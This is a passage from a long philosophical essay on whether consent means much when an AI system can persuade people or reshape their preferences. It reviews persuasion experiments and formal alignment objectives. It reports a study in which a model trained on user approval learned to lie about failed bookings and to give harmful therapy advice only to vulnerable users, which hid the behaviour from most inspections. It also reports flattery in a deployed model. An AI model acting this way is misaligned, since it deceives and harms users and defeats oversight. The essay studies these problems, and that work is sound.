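Kumar also thinks one round of questions followed by an action is too simple a picture. Respecting someone includes giving them recourse, and room to change their mind or notice things they couldn't foresee. A child who regrets choosing the park can ask to go home, but Ruth may be unable to regret the edit because it changes the preferences she would use to judge it.

### Giving up power or using it well

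Kumar suspects that the only real solution may be to reduce differences in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. He doubts that anyone could remove those differences completely, and he doesn't know how unequal parties could first agree on a fair procedure. One reader supported him by pointing out that powerful people find it hard to avoid being surrounded by sycophants. If a ruler dislikes flattery, his flatterers just have to avoid seeming to flatter him. Similarly, a system that has to show it didn't pressure Ruth might learn to disguise pressure as patience.

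Another reader recommended keeping the stronger party ignorant of what the weaker one is doing, so that it has less temptation to meddle. This was why the reader thought children's privacy so important. If the system knew less about Ruth, it couldn't predict her answers so well, but it would also be worse at explaining the operation to her.

Someone else pointed out that Kumar's list leaves out power in one part of life that affects choices in another. An employee may find it hard to turn down her boss's romantic advances because he controls her career. Similarly, if the system that would edit Ruth's brain also manages her pension, she may feel safer agreeing, even if it never mentions the pension.

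Several readers thought it would often be wrong to remove the difference in power, because an adult who gave up all advantage over a toddler would be abandoning him. One proposed that the stronger party build the best model it can of the weaker one, correct the model whenever she does something unexpected, and then give the model as much power as it has itself, so that it and the model could negotiate as equals. Someone objected that many people are very hard to model, that what they want is often indeterminate, and that nobody knows how accurate a model would need to be. A model of Ruth with the powers of a superintelligence also may not care about the same things as Ruth, and its agreement would be hypothetical consent from somebody the system had built.

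The most direct challenge came from a reader who accepted that a well-meaning and much cleverer being would often manipulate people into things they hadn't agreed to but would have if they were equally clever, as a babysitter distracts a toddler away from danger. The reader thought it should let people choose when they can understand the options and want to decide. But consent assumes that each person is the best judge of their own well-being, and this reader would want a superintelligence to keep them away from dangers too complex for them to understand.

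Another reader quoted Richard Ngo's distinction between caring about someone's welfare, caring about their ability to achieve their own goals, and caring about obeying them. Ngo thinks caring about welfare suits mainly those who are much less capable than we are or can't decide for themselves, such as infants and animals. Kumar replied that he was very wary of this because of paternalism. A toddler will grow up and can then judge how his babysitter treated him. But every adult is much less capable than a superintelligence, so the same rule would permanently put all of us in the toddler's position.

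### How much a yes shows

The problem becomes clearer in numbers. Suppose the system wants to know whether Ruth would endorse the change on reflection, meaning that she would approve of it if she had accurate information, plenty of time and nobody steering her, and judged by the preferences she has now. Before asking, it thinks the chances are even. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells it how far to revise this if she says yes:

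odds after a yes = odds before × (chance of a yes if she would endorse the change ÷ chance of a yes if she would not)

An ordinary asker might get a yes from 80% of the people who would endorse the change and 20% of those who would not. If half of the people asked would endorse it, a yes raises the odds that a given person would from even to 4 to 1, or from 50% to 80%. A strong persuader might get a yes from 99% of the first group and 95% of the second, so a yes raises the odds only to about 1.04 to 1, or 51%. The arithmetic is the same as for the adviser who argued for true and false claims equally often.

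If the ordinary asker and the strong persuader each ask 1,000 people, half of whom would endorse the change, the ordinary asker gets 500 yeses, including 100 from people who wouldn't endorse it. The strong persuader gets 970, including 475 from people who wouldn't endorse it. Anyone who compared only the consent rates would think the strong persuader had offered a much more popular change.

| Who asks | Yes from those who would endorse the change | Yes from those who would not | Probability of endorsement after a yes | After a no |
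|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asker | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Ordinary asker who tries up to ten times | Nearly 100% | 89% | 53% | Nearly 0% |
| Strong persuader | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Strong persuader who convinces few of the wrong people | 99% | 5% | 95% | 1% |

The asker in the second row has no special skill and just keeps asking until the first yes. The figures assume independent attempts, which is unrealistic because people who refuse once tend to refuse again. Still, persistence alone can make a yes nearly worthless. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, notes that AI systems don't tire and can keep talking for as long as the other person will.

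The last row shows that consent can be good evidence even when the persuader is very persuasive. Suppose a doctor explains an operation so clearly that nearly everyone it would suit accepts it, and hardly anyone else does. She is extremely persuasive, and her patients' consent is excellent evidence. Consent becomes poor evidence when a large share of the people who would not endorse the change agree to it anyway.

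A yes to the strong persuader is not evidence against the edit either. If the system was already 90% sure that Ruth would endorse it, her yes leaves it about 90% sure. That confidence comes from what the system knew before it asked, such as what she had told her sister or chosen when nobody was trying to influence her. The system would still learn a good deal from a no. If it started at 50%, a no would lower the probability to 17%, but only 3% of the people it asked would say no.

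Scott Alexander looks at the same problem from the listener's side in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and so on through several more rounds. He decided he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would accept what the professors said. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it's true, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

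Ruth could protect herself in the same way by refusing whatever the system proposes. But then nobody could tell from her refusals what she wants, and she would turn down changes she would have loved. Alexander admits that people who never learn this sort of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. He thinks they are also the only ones who can find out that something everybody believes is wrong.

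### Voluntary agreement that shows little

The claim that Ruth's yes to a strong persuader is involuntary needs its own argument. Suppose she is competent and informed, the system gives her true reasons for an hour, she may leave whenever she likes, and nothing bad will happen if she refuses. The figures of 99% and 95% describe how people like her tend to respond, and she can be highly likely to say yes without being forced to.

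Consent can also be involuntary even when the change clearly suits the person. If Ruth's landlord threatens to evict her unless she agrees to new windows, her consent is involuntary even if she has been begging for them.

To show that Ruth's yes was involuntary, one would have to find pressure or deception in the conversation, or argue that a large enough difference in power makes consent impossible. Rees and Ichikawa discuss the second idea in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, in cases such as relationships between professors and students. They agree that such relationships are wrong when they are predatory, but they deny that they are always nonconsensual, and so reject the view, tempting to many people, that they are wrong because the weaker party can't consent. On their view, one can say that the professor wronged the student without saying that the student was incapable of deciding.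 In the same way, the system may wrong Ruth by how it asks, even if she consents.

Whether her agreement still permits the edit depends on why consent matters. If it matters because it gives her the last word, as Enoch's idea of sovereignty suggests, then her agreement permits the edit even if it shows nothing about what is good for her, since adults can validly agree to things they will hate. If consent matters mainly because people tend to know what is good for them, then agreement that carries no information about this gives much weaker permission.

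Healey's account implies a different fault, because he thinks the asker should treat the other person's consent as a limit. A system that gets a yes 97% of the time is hardly limited by having to ask. It can plan the edit, book the operating theatre, and treat the conversation with Ruth as one more step in the preparations. The fault is in how the system plans, and it is there before Ruth has said anything.

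### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI system got 95% of reluctant people to agree to something like Ruth's edit, and the effects measured on other questions are much smaller. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

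One of their methods resembles a simple version of the system that searches for what will work on Ruth. The researchers trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, generated at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for the openly available models they tested, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. So the kind of power a babysitter has from knowing one particular child has contributed little so far. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

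Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026 and since revised) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a series of experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human. In the part on political attitudes, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people's attitudes by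 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. These figures allow a rough comparison with the strong persuader if we assume that 95% of initial supporters still support the policy after any of these conversations, and that a person is equally likely to start as a supporter or an opponent. Someone who supports the policy after talking to the AI would then have a 66% chance of having supported it from the start, compared with 74% to 80% for someone who supports it after talking to a human. A person's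 first opinion is only a crude substitute for what they would endorse on reflection, since some opponents may have learned something true. Even so, support after talking to the AI is still some evidence of what a person would endorse, though weaker than support after talking to a human.

The same researchers also found that people who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The political effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

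Giving consent is an act, so it may be more like signing a petition than changing an answer on an attitude scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. A conversation with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Giving people information about the issue changed their attitudes more than any other strategy did, but increased signing the least. A system could therefore get someone to sign a consent form without doing much to change their mind.

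However, an exploratory analysis found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If consent forms worked the same way, most of the extra signatures would come from people inclined to agree anyway, so a signature would keep more of its value as evidence.

People can also resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which brief warnings reduced the persuasive effect by about 48%. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

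None of these experiments measured votes or asked people to let somebody change their preferences. The participants were paid to have short conversations with strangers about policies and charities. Ruth might be harder to persuade on something that matters so much to her, or easier to persuade after a year of daily conversations with a system she trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects.

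The effects fade, which is reassuring for elections but less so for consent. If Ruth says yes on Monday and the system edits her on Tuesday, it doesn't matter that her enthusiasm would have worn off by autumn.

### Minds that somebody has designed to agree

A system that can create minds can get consent without persuading anyone. A society might allow any new digital mind as long as the mind enthusiastically consents to being created and nobody tortures it. Suppose somebody there wants a clerk who will sort records for sixteen hours a day. The system searches through possible minds and finds one that believes it has a duty to exist and to be useful. The clerk agrees enthusiastically, then suffers terribly from guilt over every record it misfiles. Nobody is torturing it, because the guilt comes from its own character.

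The rule also doesn't protect anyone else. If a man wanted to hurt Ruth, he could have the system build a mind very like hers, with the same convictions about duty and guilt, and leave it running where she would hear about it. People could add a rule against each such case as it came up, but a cleverer system would look for the cases they had missed.

It isn't clear how a mind designed to say yes could consent to being created, since nobody can ask it before it exists. The system would have to predict its answer or ask it immediately after switching it on, and the designer has determined the answer either way. The mind would be certain to say yes whether its life will be good or dreadful, so its answer is no evidence of which it will be.

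Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't think consent reliably protects even AIs as smart as a human adult, particularly when somebody has engineered the consent. They also give an example that doesn't involve engineering, in which an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to meet market demand until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

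Suppose only one of 10,000 emulated people is willing to work without pay or rest, and an employer makes a million copies of her with her permission. About 99% of the population now accepts those terms, although nobody has lied to anyone or changed anyone's mind. Each copy's consent may be genuine, but the acceptance rate is high only because the employer chose to copy her. The other 9,999 people can no longer find paid work.

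Bostrom and Shulman don't conclude that designing an AI with particular motives is generally wrong. They think an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it, but they would also avoid making a mind that will probably have a wretched life, whatever it says about having been created. The second condition rules out the clerk but not a mind that loves gardening, has a garden, and lives happily in it. Applying this condition requires a way to recognise misery without relying on the mind's own approval. Misery is fairly easy to recognise when the clerk is weeping over the files, but much harder when the clerk says its guilt is the most meaningful part of its life.

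### A well-meaning system with a mistaken ethics

A system might also persuade Ruth to adopt new moral views, which she would then use to judge changes to her desires. Suppose it sincerely concludes that longing for what one can't have is always a defect, and that people ought to have it removed. It argues for this so well that Ruth, her sister and her doctor all agree. If the system is wrong, none of them is in a good position to notice.

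Mistakes of this kind are hard to train out of a system because nobody can look up the right answer in ethics. Developers could ask philosophers to grade a model's moral arguments, but this would reward convincing arguments, whether or not they are correct. Proofs would help only with questions that can be settled from premises everyone accepts. Developers could also penalise a model whenever it convinced the graders of something later proved false, but the model might then become more careful about questions with provable answers and stay just as persuasive about everything else.

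People are poor at noticing inaccurate claims, even ones that can be checked. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The number of people who take advice from the same source also matters. Suppose that 1,000 human moralists each have an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong about preference editing. About 100 will be wrong, and roughly 900 others will be arguing against them. If a single system with the same 10% chance advises everybody, there is a 10% chance that everyone goes wrong together. Alexander got out of his cycle of rebuttals by reading other crackpots. Their theories all seemed practically proven but contradicted one another, which warned him that some of the proofs had to be bad. Someone who hears from only one brilliant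 persuader has no competing theories to provide that warning.

The error might also become permanent, because if people who accept the mistaken view have their longings removed, nobody will feel the longing that might have made them doubt it.

### Human persuaders and the cost of silence

One might reply that human persuaders raise the same doubt, and that if persuasiveness made consent worthless, most of the consent people give each other would be worthless too. Surgeons, priests and lovers regularly get people to agree to things, and some are very good at it. In the 2026 experiments, the elite debaters shifted political attitudes nearly two-thirds as much as the AI did.

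The doubt also applies to people. If a cult leader can get his followers to agree to anything, we don't treat their agreement as evidence that his proposals are good for them. But few of us meet anyone with that much influence, and most of us hear from several people who want different things. Ruth's sister wants her close by, her landlord wants the flat back, and an old neighbour keeps telling her how good the lunches are. Each of them influences her a little, and she can sometimes change their minds.

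*Artificial Influence* gives several reasons why an AI could be more persuasive than a human. It can draft many replies and send the best one, it can learn from its conversations with everyone else, and it has no reputation to protect as a person does. The last reason is weaker because the company that runs the AI does have a reputation. For now, Ruth's sister may still be better at persuading her than an AI is. The debaters and canvassers were all strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust.

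A harder reply is that a system also steers people by staying silent. Suppose Ruth is about to refuse the edit because she believes it is irreversible, but the system knows that a surgeon could reverse it. If the system stays silent to avoid influencing her, she will refuse because of a mistake it could have corrected. A system that can predict her response to everything, including silence, affects her answer whatever it does.

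Making a system less persuasive can also make it less informative. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned were also about 12 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The missing claims would have included true ones as well as false ones.

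The system can't avoid affecting Ruth's answer, but it can tell her what she would want to know, as one of the two systems did with the church tower. It can also give the same facts to somebody leaning the other way. Many people might still say yes, but they would be more likely to if the change suited them, because the facts would help them judge whether it did. One of Kumar's readers similarly suggested that a powerful AI should inform people so that they know how to use their options for their own ends, but thought this might still often look patronising.

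The system would still have to select a few facts from thousands, and Ruth might say yes after reading one honest summary and no after reading another. If so, the system could predict this, and she would probably want it to tell her before she read either. Her response to being told might be just as predictable, but she would know that neither answer is yet good evidence of what she wants.

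## Rules for systems that can influence what people want

The system that has to choose a summary for Ruth can predict what each one will do to her, but a system can also change what people want without anybody planning it. Suppose a company trains an assistant to guess what a man will want for lunch, rewarding each correct guess. He has a burger three days in five and otherwise tries whatever looks interesting, so the assistant guesses a burger every day and is right 60% of the time. Then it happens to start listing burgers first, and he gets used to ordering one nineteen days in twenty. The same guess is now right 95% of the time, though the assistant has learned nothing new about him. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, so the assistant keeps listing burgers first.

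Nora Ammann gives a similar example in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She uses the idea of "performative power", a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour by running an algorithm such as a recommender system. A firm with little performative power can only learn from past data what people will probably do, while a firm with a lot can also steer them towards behaviour it predicts well. Ammann thinks firms profit from predictable customers, and that this creates steady pressure towards simpler and more uniform values. She cites studies in which recommender systems favoured what was already popular and made people's viewing less varied.

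A researcher who had worked on such systems disputed part of this in the comments, arguing that a system might do better by making someone's tastes erratic, if they were all easy to satisfy. Most recommenders pick the item a user is most likely to click on now, and clickbait can make users harder to predict later. The researcher distinguished accidental side effects, such as the way television changed people's evenings, from influence that a system has an incentive to exert because it plans many steps ahead and would score higher if the person changed. Studies of uniform viewing have mostly found the accidental kind. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that a company or an economy may plan ahead even if its recommender doesn't.

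The researcher also argued that the problem would remain even if the company were entirely benevolent. It would still have to tell its system which changes in people are acceptable, and nobody knows how to specify that.

### Training a model on its users' approval

Developers often reward language models for approval instead of correct predictions, and a model can win approval by doing a good job or by manipulating the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of the wrong things. They took a small language model that already behaved safely and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that simulated users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

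In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask if they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave it a thumbs up for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do so.

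The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their profiles, gave them harmful advice, and treated everybody else properly. Someone who inspected 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

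Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to detect. When the model could write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not show what produced the answer.

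The experiment shows that training can produce manipulation nobody intended. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how common this would be among real people, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. A less controlled case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

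### Putting the person inside the model

The standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and a fixed function *R* gives it a reward. The system tries to maximise its total expected reward. The model does not account for a person whose view of a good result changes along the way.

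*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world, *s*, and each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The same event can therefore be worth 10 to Ruth now and 2 to her next year, and the designer has to choose which value counts.

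Their simplest example is a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. He would hate this now, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who loves the material, so each later exposure scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that scores each step by his preferences at the time breaks even at the second exposure and is ahead from the third, with no incentive to stop.

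Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | It pays to change people early so that they score better later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can hold people to old preferences, or lead them somewhere they will hate |
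| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It rules out helping people improve on that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It still rewards clickbait, and the system is less capable |
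| Privileged | A set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often the system can only do nothing |

Initial reward, which scores every outcome by a person's original preferences, can give a system an incentive to change her, even though it looks like the safest option. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would dislike it. A system that scores everything by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although each step then scores −10 by his new preferences. His preferences change as a result of pursuing the old ones, without anyone intending it.

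Another possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans, but in general no planning horizon avoids the problems of both long and short planning. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long planning for a person with two possible states of mind, where one irreversible action moves her from the first to the second. If a real-time score would on average be even slightly higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make it. For example, a change that lowers the score by 1,000 points today but then adds one extra point a day produces a net gain in under three years. A shorter horizon removes such slow schemes, but a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait and ignore the trust it loses.

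ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. A plan passes if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, or in symbols

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(plan) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every θ,

where *EU* is the total reward to expect. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. This guarantees that no version of the person has reason to wish the system away. It also gives every version a veto, including any that a cult could produce. Bob as he is and Bob the conspiracy theorist veto each other's plans, which leaves doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such a case developers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

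All of this assumes that the designer knows the person's possible preferences, how they change, and what would count as doing nothing. Real designers don't know any of these for certain, so better data about people wouldn't by itself settle which objective to use.

### Scoring jazz and the cult

Daniel came to love jazz by going to concerts, and Elsa came to love it in a cult. Suppose a system can do any of four things for someone who finds jazz dull, and the figures below are totals for the whole result.

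| What the system does | Score by the old preferences | Score by the preferences the person ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | 5 | 5 |
| Plain service, such as finding cheaper tickets to films the person already likes | 6 | 6 |
| Helps the person explore jazz freely | 4 | 10 |
| Hands the person over to the cult | 4 | 10 |

A system that scores by the new preferences accepts both ways of coming to love jazz and could choose either. A system that scores by the old preferences rejects both, because each scores 4 and doing nothing scores 5, and finds the cheap tickets instead. ParetoUD rejects both for the same reason. It allows the tickets only if a jazz lover would also rate them above doing nothing.

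Mixing the two scores doesn't help. If the old preferences have a weight of *w* and the new ones a weight of 1 − *w*, the concerts and the cult both score 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*). That beats the plain service when *w* is below two-thirds, so the system accepts both changes below that weight and rejects both above it. Scoring by the preferences the person would have had anyway doesn't help either. If they would never have liked jazz, the rule rejects both changes, and if they would eventually have discovered it on their own, the cult scores 10.

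The bottom two rows are identical, so no formula that uses only these numbers can treat them differently. Elsa's cult may deserve a lower score because life in a cult is frightening, but a more pleasant cult with better drugs could still produce the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues note the same problem in their own model, where a different story with the same mathematics can make an unwelcome influence look desirable. Zinke's Preference Principle, which allows changes only to preferences that can't be satisfied, would rule out Daniel's change as well as Elsa's. A rule that distinguishes the two cases has to depend on how the change happens.

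### Asking people how they are willing to change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people have preferences about how their preferences change, as well as about the result. They call preferences about preferences "meta-preferences", and those about how preferences form "preference-change preferences". For example, Ruth is willing to let a friend, but not a drug, rid her of her longing.

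This separates the bottom two rows of the table. Daniel wanted to find out whether he could like jazz by listening to it, while Elsa presumably never wanted anyone to drug her into liking it. It also lets a system help with changes people would welcome, which most of the eight objectives make difficult. Franklin and colleagues think a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also warn against assuming that people's real wishes are the ones they have after calm reflection, because some people feel their true preferences come out when they are emotional.

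Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to get people's permission before showing them anything likely to change them. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers before they watch a film. They also suggest that a system show its users the preferences it has inferred. If a woman sees that she is listed as loving 1970s musicals, she can explain that her visiting mother was the one watching them, and the system can ignore that week's viewing.

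Film ratings work partly because the people who issue them don't gain when somebody buys a ticket. A system that gains when people agree can choose the moment and the words that will get them to agree, as Kumar's babysitter does without meaning to. It would be better if somebody else asked Ruth about this before the system had anything to gain from her answer, and kept a record that the system couldn't revise. But many people have no recorded view. Finley, who became obsessed with jazz through recommended videos, had never thought about whether an algorithm should do that. The designer still has to decide what the system may do when a person hasn't given a view.

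### Taking away the reward for influence

Designers could instead score the system without counting anything it gains by changing the person. Ashton and Franklin briefly describe work of this kind by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt on "path-specific objectives". The designer traces the causal routes by which an action raises the score, and stops the system from using those that run through a change in preferences.

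Suppose the system could repaint Ruth's flat. Repainting could raise its score both by bringing the flat closer to what she wants and by making her like the flat more. A path-specific objective would count the first effect and ignore the second, for instance by scoring the new paint against the wishes she would have had without it. The system would then have no incentive to repaint in order to change what she wants.

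The system has no reason to avoid changing her either. If the cheapest paint happens to end her attachment to the village, the system will still use it, and it might just as readily have chosen one that made her miserable. Removing the incentive prevents scheming but not accidents, and the researcher who answered Ammann thought most of the known effects of recommenders were accidents. As Derek's case shows, a system can also change someone by pursuing what they already want.

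Ashton and Franklin's objection, that it matters whether the person welcomes the change, applies here too. When the effect on taste is left out, the concerts and the cult both score 4, and the system offers neither. An earlier method penalised a recommender for shifting people's preferences "unnaturally". It counted as natural whatever shifts would follow from showing people a random selection of items, which seems an odd standard for a human life. The researcher who replied to Ammann had helped to develop this method, and conceded that it might prevent some good changes but thought it would at least limit how bad the system's effects could be.

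### Leaving changes of value to the user

A short post called *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes that a superintelligence should supply accurate facts, valid inferences and the best plan for achieving what the user values, but that only the user may change those values. The author would still like to discuss values with an AI, as long as each side is about equally likely to change its mind, so that persuasion isn't one-sided.

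A reader said that this was the same as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew and understood more. The author disagreed. Under that proposal, the AI predicts a person's improved values and may override her present ones, which the author's rule forbids. The author allows a possible exception for people with extremely dangerous values, but somebody would have to decide who those people are.

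Facts and values can't be separated as cleanly as this rule requires. The system that kept telling Ruth about damp cottages and quarrelling families gave her only accurate facts and left the final step to her. To protect her, the rule would also have to cover which facts the system selects and why.

One could at least measure, over many conversations, whether both sides are equally likely to change their minds. The leaders of Elsa's cult would fail this test, since none of them ever comes to find jazz dull. But the friend who took Daniel to the concert would probably fail it too, because he already loved jazz and was unlikely to stop. A history teacher who passed by coming to agree with her pupils half the time would be a bad teacher. A system could also pass by giving way on matters with little bearing on its goals, such as whether Ruth's kitchen should be yellow, and never on where she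 should live.

### Limiting how far a system may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that systems will inevitably shape what people want, so they aim to govern that influence rather than eliminate it. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only plans that meet five constraints.

- **Inner coherence:** it must not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values too much against one another.
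- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not regret the course of events too much when she looks back from the end.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or lessons with a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not become less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

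A competent cult could meet several of these criteria. Elsa looks back with approval because the cult has changed the preferences she judges by. If her whole life now revolves around jazz, she may have less inner conflict than most people. If the cult tells no lies about jazz, it doesn't damage her factual beliefs.

Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it, and cap both the gap at every moment and the sum of the gaps over time. But Daniel and Elsa end up with the same love of jazz, so if their changes take equally long, their gaps are equal too. A lasting change also keeps adding to the sum. If loving jazz puts Daniel one unit from the baseline, he adds one unit every week for as long as he loves it, and reaches a cap of 100 in about two years. A cap on the total change wouldn't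 have this effect, but it still wouldn't distinguish concerts from a cult.

Empowerment comes closest to doing so, because Daniel could stop whenever he liked and Elsa couldn't. The empowerment requirement resembles Ammann's criterion of control over the process. But it weakens as the system becomes surer of what a person wants, so it would be especially weak for a devoted cult member, whose wants are easy to predict.

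Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave a lot unspecified, including how to represent preferences, how to measure the gaps, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits someone at risk of manipulation but not someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their suggestion that requirements should get stricter as a system's influence grows is easier to apply. A weather app needs only light requirements, while an assistant that talks to Ruth every day for years needs strict ones.

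### Cooperation that depends on consent

The remaining possibility is that a system shouldn't maximise a score for helping people at all. In *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, a post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Consent* page, Abram Demski raises the idea that a system could cooperate with someone by doing what they consent to, instead of working out what would be best for them and doing that.

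The effect of a consent rule depends on whether consent is rewarded or required. If designers reward the system for each yes, it becomes the strong persuader described in the previous section. If the system only needs a yes before it can act, it gains nothing from the yes itself, but it may still gain from what the yes allows it to do. A commenter on a related discussion predicted that the goal-seeking parts of an AI would find ways around any rules added by training. The commenter expected a superintelligent assistant to ask permission before each unusual step, but always in a way that would get a yes.

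A reader of Demski's post hoped that rules of conduct would be more forgiving than goals, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to a very bad result while a slightly wrong rule might not. The reply was that somebody still has to search for good rules, and a search with a slightly wrong target can also lead to a very bad result. Both points seem right, the first about how a system acts once it has its rules and the second about how those rules are found. A system that wants little and makes some mistakes in asking permission is less alarming than one that always asks correctly but strongly wants to operate.

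### Advisers, delays and ways back

Rules inside a system depend on its developers having built it correctly. Other people can provide some protection if they haven't.

An independent adviser gives Ruth a second opinion on the edit, much as Long wants a counsellor for people who ask for anti-love drugs. The adviser shouldn't lose money if Ruth refuses, and should hear from her before hearing from the system, which could otherwise persuade them both. Another AI with the same training may share the system's mistakes. It would help if the adviser had records that Ruth can't easily get, such as what the developers rewarded and which other approaches the system considered.

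A waiting period is useful because the effects of persuasion fade. A yes to the strong persuader raised the probability that Ruth would endorse the edit only from 50% to 51%. Suppose everyone waits a month without hearing from the system, then answers again. If 95% of the people who would endorse the edit and 40% of the others say yes both times, two yeses raise the probability to about 70%. These figures are invented, but a delay helps whenever unwelcome agreement fades faster than welcome agreement. If the system keeps talking to her every evening, the month may just give it more time to persuade her.

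The right to stop a change is most useful before the change takes hold. Ruth could press a button to end a gradual edit, but by June she no longer wants to. The designers could make each month's edit expire unless she renews it after spending some days with her old wishes restored. This would be tedious, and people who had lost a painful craving might hate getting it back, so the rule suits edits to a wish like Ruth's better than edits to an addiction.

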